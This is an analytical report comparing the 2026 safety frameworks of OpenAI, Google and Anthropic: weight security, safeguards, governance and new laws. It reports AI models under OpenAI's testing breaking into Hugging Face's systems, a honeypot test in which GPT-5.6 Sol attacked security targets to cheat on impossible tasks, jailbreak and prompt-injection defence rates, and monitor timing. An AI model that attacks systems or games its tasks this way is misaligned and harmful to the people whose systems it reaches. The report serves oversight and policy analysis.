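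For biological and other weapons, Google argues that the people a model would help most are not capable enough to steal it. A small group that needs a chatbot to grow a pathogen probably can't break into Google. But the group could get the weights from a more capable attacker who steals them and then publishes or sells them, and Google itself lists a leak as a danger.

The recommendation for cyberattack is harder to defend. Google says well-resourced states might want a model with this capability, then recommends a security level that isn't designed to stop them. It counts on automated defence and other adaptations to limit the damage after a theft. If those defences arrive late, the model will have had too little protection from the attackers most interested in it.

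Google recommends security level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress. It doesn't recommend a higher level because it expects the acceleration to come from many models built into a company's working methods, so the weights alone would be worth less to a thief. Level 3 may add controls that prevent anyone from getting access alone. Google recommends level 4 once a model can automate the work of a research team. At that level, a company may also isolate the weights and strengthen its data centres.

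#### Anthropic's exclusions

Until May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Since then, it has excluded any insider who is sophisticated or works for a state, because Anthropic considers a jailbreak more likely than a theft to spread an unguarded model widely.

That comparison may be right, but one employee who stole the weights and published them would still give everyone a model without safeguards at once. Anthropic could reply that few employees can do this. It plans to reduce the number further by giving staff only temporary access to the weights and requiring a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval.

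Anthropic gave a separate reason for its AI research threshold, which was that the main danger was a model sabotaging the company from within, and this doesn't depend on theft. It now makes a much broader recommendation for the industry, that once AI can automate research, developers should protect their models even from insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive.

Anthropic recommends level 4 security for that threshold and for new weapons, but only as a rough guide, because the exact requirement depends on who is likely to attack. If rival developers all had to follow credible safety rules, they would not have to treat one another as threats and could concentrate on attackers not covered by those rules.

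#### OpenAI's list of practices

OpenAI requires its High security standard for every model that reaches High, but doesn't tie it to a RAND level. The standard is a list of practices, including:

- several overlapping barriers, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights;
- access only for people who need it, with strong authentication and regular reviews;
- checks on outside software and suppliers;
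- approval by more than one person for changes to critical systems;
- staff on call at all hours to respond to intrusions;
- regular audits by outsiders, with public summaries of the main results.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says these are good directions but finds it "impossible to evaluate security level based on principles like these". A company could follow every item and stop only criminals, or follow them much more thoroughly and stop some states. The paper also finds the standard short on accountability, which is a little harsh given the outside audits. But an auditor who checks that a company reviews access regularly hasn't shown which attackers the company can keep out.

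### Adding theft to the residual risk

If someone steals the model, none of OpenAI's three claims about malicious users holds, because the thief can remove the refusals, run the model unmonitored and share it with anyone. Later improvements to the classifiers don't help, because OpenAI doesn't control the stolen copy.

The earlier example of a biological threat shows how much this matters. The unguarded model added 0.9 expected attacks a year, and safeguards reduced this to 0.045. Now suppose that the chance of a theft is 5 percent, and that a stolen copy would reach every group that wants one for the whole year:

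0.95 × 0.045 + 0.05 × 0.9 ≈ 0.088 a year

The chance of theft almost doubles the residual risk. Even perfect safeguards would leave 0.045 attacks a year, all from the stolen model. To meet a limit of 0.02 with perfect safeguards, the company would have to keep the chance of theft below about 2.2 percent. The risk also grows over time, because a company can't recover a copied file. If the chance of theft is 5 percent a year, the chance of at least one theft within five years is about 23 percent.

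The result depends on who steals the model. If a spy agency stole the weights and kept them to itself, these groups would gain nothing. If the copy reached only a tenth of the groups, the theft would add a tenth as much risk. This supports Google's and Anthropic's decision to consider particular attackers, but they also have to consider what an attacker would do with the stolen model.

Anthropic's recommendation for the industry handles this best, because it calls for one argument covering harm through both a company's products and theft of the weights. OpenAI's Safeguards Report can also combine the two kinds of harm, since it must link each route to harm with both safeguards and security controls. Google sets separate conditions for deployment safeguards and security. In the example, the safeguards leave 0.045 attacks a year and the chance of theft adds about 0.043. A company that applied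 a limit of 0.05 to each figure separately would approve the model, even though the total of about 0.088 is well over the limit.

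## Safeguards before training, internal use and release

Theft and sabotage can happen before a model is released. The weights exist from the start of training, and staff have to give a new model tools and computer access to find out what it can do. A company that adds protections only at release therefore faces these risks without them until then. The three frameworks differ on how early protections must be in place. In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its strictest rule on this for the first time.

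### When each protection is due

When a model reaches OpenAI's High capability threshold, OpenAI requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. When a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI requires both during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

A model that is High in cyberattack also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. For a model that is High in AI research, the framework's table lists only security controls, although OpenAI's own researchers are likely to be its main users. OpenAI must add a report on misalignment safeguards if such a model can also carry out a long, harmful plan without human direction. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to internal use, because the 2023 version had only one sentence on misalignment.

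Google requires deployment safeguards before external release and, for automated AI research and misalignment, also before high-risk internal use. It doesn't require them for further development, so it could keep training a model that had crossed a threshold while the safeguards were unfinished. This is defensible for biological weapons, since a model that only Google's staff can reach won't help a terrorist unless someone steals it. It is harder to defend for a model that can attack computers by itself, because the model could attack the computers Google uses to train and test it.

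Anthropic's policy has few rules specific to training, internal use or release. Its Risk Reports analyse the models it has released and certain models it uses only internally. Until February 2026, its promise to keep risk acceptable covered training as well as deployment.

| Stage | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further development | High: security controls. Critical: safeguards and security controls | No deployment safeguards; recommended security for the weights | Delay in certain competitive situations |
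| Internal use | High in cyberattack: misalignment safeguards before large-scale use. Critical: full safeguards | Safeguards before high-risk use, for AI research and misalignment | Analysis of certain models in Risk Reports |
| External release | Safeguards for High and Critical models | Safeguards for models that have reached a threshold | Company plans for each threshold, and a judgement on risks and benefits |

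OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would treat a model with exceptional hacking skills differently. OpenAI would have to protect it during training. Google's cyber threshold concerns misuse, so Google could wait until release to finish the deployment safeguards, unless the model also reached the threshold for stealth and situational awareness. Anthropic's table has no threshold for cyberattack.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

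The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why it matters when developers apply safeguards. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and had reduced their refusals of cyber requests for the test. The models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

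No rule about release would have prevented this, because the models were still inside OpenAI's testing programme. OpenAI later tested the safeguards then used in its products and concluded they would have stopped the attack. But it had switched them off for the evaluation, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported. OpenAI was also not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin.

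OpenAI's framework partly explains why the models were so poorly restrained. Its capability tests use a version of the model that almost never refuses. This is a sound way to measure ability, but it means the most dangerous version may run during the test. Version 2 of the framework requires misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High for cyberattack capability, and it is unclear whether an evaluation counts as such a deployment.

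OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. After the break-in, it temporarily stopped running frontier models on its research computers if the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

### Four weeks from warning to release

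Astra played no part in the break-in. On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in the model. The next day it announced this conclusion and tighter security, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger encryption of the weights, and monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent.

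The pause covered only work that fell short of these requirements. A training run could continue if it already met them, or resume once staff had moved it to a compliant environment. By 18 August some Astra training and evaluation met the standard, but a "significant number" of workloads still did not. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

Two other pauses overlapped with this one. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned run for longer. In August the company gave both the break-in and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. In September it linked the two-week pause to the break-in, so that pause might well have happened even if Astra had scored lower.

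Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* cautioned that the pause was "narrower than the word implies". Both are right, because the delay was costly and new for OpenAI, but the company never completely stopped developing its most capable models.

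OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed that Astra was Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

### What Astra could do

OpenAI's evidence began with ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, using far less text. During the test, it also found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack.

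Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that began when the browser opened a file. The attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra could do what only very skilled attackers could do before. A model qualifies as Critical if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given a general goal. OpenAI's summary of its finding matches the first criterion, but the unknown flaws described in its announcement were in browser software and one operating system, so "many" was partly an inference. OpenAI also ran private benchmarks, and it may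 have reasoned that a model able to defeat such well-defended software could defeat much else. The browser attack might also count towards the second criterion, but OpenAI didn't describe how much direction the experts gave. The rating was sensible, given the harm that could follow from wrongly deciding that Astra wasn't Critical.

### The safeguards and their results

OpenAI had to guard against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra attacking something without permission.

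Against misuse, it trained Astra to refuse more reliably. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, the model refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through therefore fell from 41 percent to 8.5 percent, a nearly fivefold improvement. It matters less against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent chance of success at those rates, ten attempts would give:

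Sol: 1 − 0.59¹⁰ ≈ 99 percent

Astra: 1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59 percent

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also has safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers and stricter limits for suspicious accounts. But the calculation shows why refusals alone couldn't justify release.

The comparison with Sol may also overstate Astra's advantage. OpenAI explains in its system card that it generated the fixed set of jailbreak prompts using automated attackers trying to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. To check whether Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training. It also tested Astra against attackers that adapted over several turns, and counted the defence as successful only if every attempt failed. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

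An outsider might also hijack Astra while it works for an honest user, by hiding instructions in a web page or document that it reads. In OpenAI's tests of these attacks, the defence rate rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, which cut failures about eighteenfold. This reduction is valuable because Astra could do so much damage under someone else's control.

#### Would Astra attack on its own?

To test for misalignment, OpenAI adapted the kind of evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack. It gave models the hardest tasks, some of them impossible, and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. A model could "cheat" by attacking these targets instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests. Astra never did, and it solved some of the tasks legitimately.

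The difference between Astra and Sol is too large to dismiss, but "never" applies only to this test. If OpenAI had run 100 trials, a model that cheated 3 percent of the time would have had about a 5 percent chance of completing them all without cheating. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in its tests didn't show that Astra was reliable elsewhere.

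A broader simulation supports that warning. Over more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, which is a real improvement but far from eliminating them. The simulation is probably a better guide than the honeypot to what Astra would do in use, because its tasks covered a wider range of ordinary work, while the honeypot resembled an incident that OpenAI already knew about.

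Before using Astra widely inside the company, OpenAI therefore required it to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use. OpenAI also added monitors that examine the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task, but it disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's.

The monitoring that OpenAI described in August could take an hour to pause work, which is slow compared with a computer attack. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to establish that the most serious kind of alert was false before they had to pause the work. By November, OpenAI could stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). It had also begun to stop work automatically if monitors detected that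 a model in training had reached the internet. The automatic stop is probably the more important change, because the 35 seconds start only after someone has decided to act.

#### Who got the full model

After a small group of testers, OpenAI planned to extend access to Astra's advanced cyber functions through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems. The published capability results came from the version with these functions, so they overstate what an ordinary customer could get from the product.

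OpenAI acknowledged that the restriction would prevent some agencies and businesses from using Astra to fix their own security weaknesses, Axios reported. The monitors could also stop legitimate work unrelated to security, especially long tasks. Users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex could review a flagged action and continue, but when developers had built Astra into their own software, the task stopped.

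### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a "Critical standard". OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

OpenAI didn't publish the update in time. It confirmed Astra's rating on 1 September, and version 2 was still the newest text in early December. In November the company released a second Critical model, GPT-6.2 Astra, under the same document. OpenAI didn't strictly break a commitment, because it had written "expect" rather than "promise". But readers had good reason to rely on written rules for Critical models being in place before such models existed.

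Whether OpenAI broke the rule about halting is harder to settle, because it depends on when the duty began and what counts as specifying a standard.

On a strict reading, the duty began on 7 August, because a rule meant to prevent catastrophe should apply while the company can't rule out the danger. OpenAI should then have stopped all development of Astra until it had a complete standard. But on 18 August, some Astra training was continuing while OpenAI was still defining and introducing its stronger security requirements.

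The framework's wording gives OpenAI a reasonable defence. The table requires the halt once a model has reached Critical, and OpenAI made that finding only on 1 September. For models it forecasts will reach Critical, the framework requires additional safeguards during development, and OpenAI introduced those at once. When it confirmed the rating, OpenAI also set out its two requirements for models with Astra's cyber abilities, one covering malicious users and the other harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI could call these requirements the standard, since the framework doesn't specify how detailed a standard must be or where the company must publish it.

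OpenAI controls the date of the formal finding, which weakens this defence. It confirmed that Astra was Critical in the same announcement that declared the safeguards sufficient, so the model was never officially Critical and unprotected. If a company can always finish its safeguards before making the finding, the duty to halt will never apply. The two requirements are also goals, with no figures for how reliably the safeguards must achieve them. They apply only to cyberattack, which leaves the Critical thresholds for biology and AI research without a published standard.

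OpenAI didn't address the halt rule in its announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September. In the system card, it wrote that the framework "requires safeguards even for internal deployment", which is true but leaves out the instruction to stop. Fortune wrote that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this threshold, while Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* described a requirement to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

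OpenAI seems to have served much of the rule's purpose without following its plainest meaning. It delayed valuable work, strengthened its security and didn't release Astra until it had tested new safeguards. A partial pause may have been safer than a total one, because staff needed to run Astra to test those safeguards. But if OpenAI thought so, it could have written an exception for safety work into the framework, as it had in 2023.

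The 2023 framework would have been harder to meet in another way, because OpenAI would have needed to bring Astra's score down to high to continue development and to medium to release it. OpenAI would also have needed dependable evidence that the model wouldn't start Critical-level tasks unless told to, which is close to what the honeypot test was designed to provide. Under version 2, OpenAI only had to judge that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

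### The promised rewrite

On 18 August OpenAI said it would revise the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment, and to reflect the abilities of future models and the environments they work in. The company has since published some of what a new version might contain.

On 28 September OpenAI issued guidelines for safety documentation during training. They cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify them. On 18 November it described its safeguards in three stages. During research, it contains models in isolated environments. For internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse at scale.

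This structure would fix a weakness in version 2, which is much more detailed about release than about what happens before it. The Hugging Face models would fall under the research stage, where isolation and monitoring matter most. But the documents describe OpenAI's current practices without requiring the company to follow them in future, so it can change them without announcing that it has lowered a standard. The documents also don't supply the missing Critical standard.

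The gap could soon matter again, because GPT-6.2 Astra is already High in AI research and a model that reached Critical there would trigger the same instruction to halt. Isolating the model and restricting its access, as was done in August, would be harder this time, because a model that automates research is useful mainly when it can access researchers' code and computers.

### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

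Anthropic also slowed down, though no threshold required it to. On 30 November its chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented this and other measures as first steps towards the industry-wide laws he was proposing.

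Anthropic decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time. It wanted to use the delay mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes in full the passage on the delay, which adds that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the decision.

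Anthropic has two further safeguards that apply after training starts. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after producing each new frontier model before using it for research into more capable AI.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required none of these actions, which Amodei calls "voluntary and unilateral". For chemical and biological misuse, the policy commits Anthropic to keeping its classifiers at least as robust as the first ones, so it could have kept releasing models without improving the classifiers. The policy has no 14-day wait. It requires Anthropic to delay a model only past the threshold for automated AI research, and only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close competitors can make a strong argument for safety. Amodei describes a race in which leading US companies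 are rarely more than a few months apart, which doesn't suggest that Anthropic has a clear lead.

Anthropic's old promise, which it dropped in February, could have required a step like the delay to pretraining. The delay also weakens the company's argument that stopping unilaterally has too many drawbacks to be worthwhile, at least for a six-week stop. Anthropic could reply that the new policy was meant to leave this kind of choice open. A company can manage a short delay at a time it chooses much more easily than an indefinite one triggered by a test result.

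#### How much the delay achieves

Amodei considers a six-week delay "very substantial" given how close the competitors are. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is presumably partly because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The two judgements are compatible, because a company can lose much of its lead in six weeks even if the delay barely changes when the technology arrives.

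Lifland called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thought it didn't go far enough. He and his colleagues believe making the risk very small would require slowing AI development for many years, and therefore probably an agreement with China. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

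Even a short delay can be useful if the company does something specific with it. Better security for the weights lasts beyond January, and it is easier to add before a valuable new model exists. The 14-day wait is harder to assess. It gives staff time to notice a problem before a new model starts helping to build its successor, but it can end before they have found out what they need to know. OpenAI's requirement that Astra pass alignment tests before internal use is stronger in this respect, provided the tests are good.

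Amodei hopes to formalise Anthropic's steps over time. Until the company does so, it can start pretraining in January, or end the other two measures, without changing its policy.

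## Who decides, and what binds the developer

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive makes the final decision, alone or with one colleague, on whether a dangerous model's safeguards are good enough. Google doesn't name the person or committee that decides. Laws in California and the European Union now make some of the companies' promises enforceable, and a New York law will follow in January 2027. But these laws mostly let each company decide how demanding its promises should be.

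### Who can block a release

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a person the chief executive designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Role of the board | Can review and reverse a decision | Receives the report after approval | Not stated |
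| Role of outsiders | Testing, if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | Review of Risk Reports, compulsory in some cases | Consultation as needed |

If OpenAI's tests show that a new model is High in biology, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend against releasing it but can't stop the release. OpenAI specifies that the group has no power to "filibuster" and that leadership can decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and appoints its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs.

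The board is the main check on the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review the chief executive's decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. But the framework doesn't require the committee to review a release beforehand, so a reversal could mean withdrawing a product that people already use. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, and could find out that the chief executive had overruled it. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but doesn't promise to disclose that the chief executive overruled the group.

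OpenAI has also reorganised the staff who assess these risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, different people are in charge of different risks. This arrangement suits tests of a single ability, but someone still has to notice when a skill in one area undermines the safeguards in another.

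At Anthropic, staff critique the draft Risk Report before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to approve it and any plans that depend on it. Anthropic sends the report to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after both have approved it, unless the decision rests heavily on a comparison with rivals.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives complaints that the company has broken it. This is a lot of power for one employee, and Anthropic has added some protection against misuse. Staff can complain anonymously, or to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. A complaint about the officer can go to a member of the Board, which also receives quarterly updates on all complaints, including those Anthropic couldn't substantiate.

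Google describes its governance in a single paragraph, which mentions reviews and "escalation procedures" but names no committee or executive. A reader can't tell whether the "appropriate governance function" consists of safety researchers or product managers, or whether anyone can overrule it. If this function judges the remaining risk acceptable, it can let a small group of trusted testers use a model before Google completes its capability assessment.

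### What outsiders see, and when

Anthropic has the most detailed rules for outside review, but they currently require a review in few cases. A review is compulsory if a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic doesn't think any of its models has crossed that threshold, so the policy didn't automatically require the reviews of the August report that METR and others published. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to demand a review.

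Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers for compulsory reviews can't have a financial interest in the company, or a family member, romantic partner or housemate who works there. Their organisation shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its success. The Trust must approve the reviewers. They receive the material under review with only legally necessary redactions, and can publish their disagreements without revealing confidential details.

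The timing makes these reviews less useful as a check on release. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the Board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their findings can appear more than a month after the chief executive has approved the report. Anthropic wants to move the review ahead of the Board's, and may later require this. Until then, reviewers may find a serious mistake only after the company has carried out its decision.

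Anthropic's staff can see more of its Risk Reports than the public can. All staff with regular clearance were previously supposed to receive the full report. Since July 2026, it must go to at least 200 employees, while staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That is a reasonable security measure, but it leaves fewer people able to notice when a redaction hides something important.

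About once a year, Anthropic also pays an outside organisation to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer doesn't assess whether the decisions were right, so the company could pass by writing every report on time and getting every signature, even if the reports badly underestimated the risk.

OpenAI's rules on outside testing depend more on its own judgement. If it thinks a model needs deeper testing, it will work with outsiders "when available and feasible". The Safety Advisory Group may also seek independent opinions on the evidence. Google may involve outside experts and governments where it considers this appropriate. Neither framework gives an outsider the right to see the evidence before a release.

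### Changing the rules near a threshold

The people who apply a framework can also propose changes to it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the Board approves them after consulting the Trust. Changing the policy requires more approval than most releases do. Anthropic must publish the new text, with a list of the changes, by the day it takes effect.

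OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework*, and leadership decides on them, as it does for releases. The company must review the framework at least once a year but doesn't have to change it. Google also reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is inadequate or that the company hasn't followed it. Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" then examine the new version.

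None of the three frameworks requires a waiting period between changing a rule and relying on the change. A company could lower a security requirement on Monday and on Tuesday release a model that would have failed the old one. Anthropic came close to this when it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it first had to meet it.

The companies say their revisions reflect what they have learned, and some clearly do. Anthropic, for example, lengthened the interval between tests. It also stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards when a model could copy itself and survive independently, after concluding that the level it had set for that ability didn't justify them. Reaching that level prompted more testing instead. Anthropic has also used revisions to add checks, such as the Trust's power to demand a review.

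Other changes look more like retreat. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It argued that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The argument is sound, but the new promise doesn't fully replace the old commitment, which required the company to write its next tests before it had a model that might fail them.

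In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the list of public goals that accompanies its policy, Anthropic says it will try to avoid making a goal less ambitious simply because it can't meet it. This would also be a good rule for changes to the thresholds and safeguards, but the policy applies it only to the Roadmap. The rule also depends on the company being honest about its reasons, since it can usually find technical grounds for criticising a requirement that has become inconvenient.

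OpenAI began its rewrite under similar pressure, when Astra was close to or past a threshold. According to Axios, the company told reporters that its new measures were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. At least some of its practices became stricter before it changed the framework's text. Constantin reported that OpenAI made its new monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol. A company can strengthen or withdraw safeguards this way without amending its framework.

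### What the law adds

Three sets of legal rules now apply, or soon will, to the largest developers.

| Law | Dates | Main duty concerning frameworks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
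| European Union, AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Set criteria for acceptable risk and proceed only if a model meets them | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Fines can be much larger in the EU than in California. A company with €30 billion in annual turnover could be fined €900 million in the EU, but it would have to commit hundreds of separate violations in California to owe as much.

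#### California and New York

According to Longterm Wiki, SB 53 applies in full to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's attorney general enforces it. Developers' central duty, according to a California State Assembly summary of the bill, is to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

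Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Management within 15 days. If an incident presents an imminent threat, they must report it to law enforcement within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report dangers. These employees are often the only people who can compare a published framework with what the company does.

If a company materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This helps anyone studying the change later, but the company could release a model under the new framework before the public has seen either the text or the reasons. National Law Review advises companies to treat the framework as a living document instead of a "static compliance filing". This is good advice, though a document that changes easily is also harder to enforce.

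A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have set a stricter standard by banning the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and the legislature agreed to remove the ban and bring the bill much closer to California's law. The final version gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

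#### A duty to keep one's own promises

A duty to follow a framework doesn't determine how strict the framework must be. Suppose one company promises safeguards that stop 97.8 percent of the attacks its model would otherwise add, but its safeguards stop only 95 percent. Another promises to use its best judgement and releases an equally capable model with safeguards that stop 80 percent. Only the first company has broken its promise, even though the second company's safeguards let through four times as many attacks.

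California's approach can still make companies more careful. It requires them to publish a plan, protects employees who expose a breach, and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic supported the law partly because it preserved "flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". That flexibility lets a developer replace an outdated safeguard, but it also means a cautious company can take on more legal risk than a careless one by making clearer promises.

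Companies can limit this risk by putting their most demanding promises in a separate document. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the one California's law requires. Its third tier for cyberattack repeats the Critical threshold of the *Preparedness Framework*, but the document omits the instruction to halt development and refers to the *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go beyond the law. A regulator might argue that the two documents belong together, or that breaking a public promise is misleading, but the halt rule would be easier to enforce if OpenAI had included it in the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

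Anthropic's separate compliance framework covers nuclear risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), while the *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no threshold for them. The legal framework can therefore be broader than the voluntary policy in some areas and weaker in others.

#### The European Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, which include large-scale harm to public safety. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements by other means.

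The Code's safety and security chapter lists four risks that every signatory must consider: cyberattack, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each, the developer should define risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. The developer then sets acceptance criteria for judging the risk at a given tier, and proceeds with development or release only if the risk is acceptable.

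These decisions need a safety margin to allow for errors in the tests, later improvements in the model and the failure of safeguards. For example, if a score of 70 indicated a dangerous capability and the test could be wrong by 10 points, a developer might treat any model that scores 60 or more as dangerous. OpenAI gives its precautionary rulings as an example of such a margin. They cover uncertainty about capability, but OpenAI gives no comparable example for safeguards, such as requiring them to work better than it estimates is necessary.

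OpenAI must also document why it considers a model's risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. Stating these conditions in advance could answer one of the main objections to a sufficiency judgement, but OpenAI doesn't promise to publish them for each model.

Tiers can become outdated quickly. OpenAI's public document has three tiers for cyberattack, and OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, which has the same definition as the third. The document has no fourth tier for a later model to reach, and it still has no tiers for manipulation, a risk named in the Code. It is a public summary, so the full version may fill these gaps, but outsiders can't check.

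A company can produce much of the required text from a template. METR (2025) published an example framework, based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter, with sample wording and blank sections for companies to fill in. It includes estimates of when a developer expects its models to reach higher tiers, which the three companies' voluntary frameworks don't require. METR cautions that the example isn't necessarily its idea of a good framework. Two companies could use the same template and enter very different levels of acceptable risk.

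The EU still has more power than California over the substance of these frameworks. The Act requires companies to mitigate systemic risk, so the European Commission can question whether a company's criteria are good enough, and can ultimately restrict a model or order its withdrawal. How much this adds will depend on whether the Commission, which gained the power to impose fines only four months ago, is willing to reject a large developer's definition of "acceptable" risk.

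### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, just over a month after California's law took effect, a watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that the *Preparedness Framework* therefore required safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI hadn't put in place.

OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also act alone for long periods, and that it didn't believe GPT-5.3-Codex could. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

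The framework's text partly supports each side. Its column of required safeguards lists protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of any model that is High in cybersecurity, with no condition about autonomy. The neighbouring column explains the danger by describing what such models could do "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI treated this explanation as a limit on the requirement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had included the same requirement in its summary of the rules, but qualified it with "probably".

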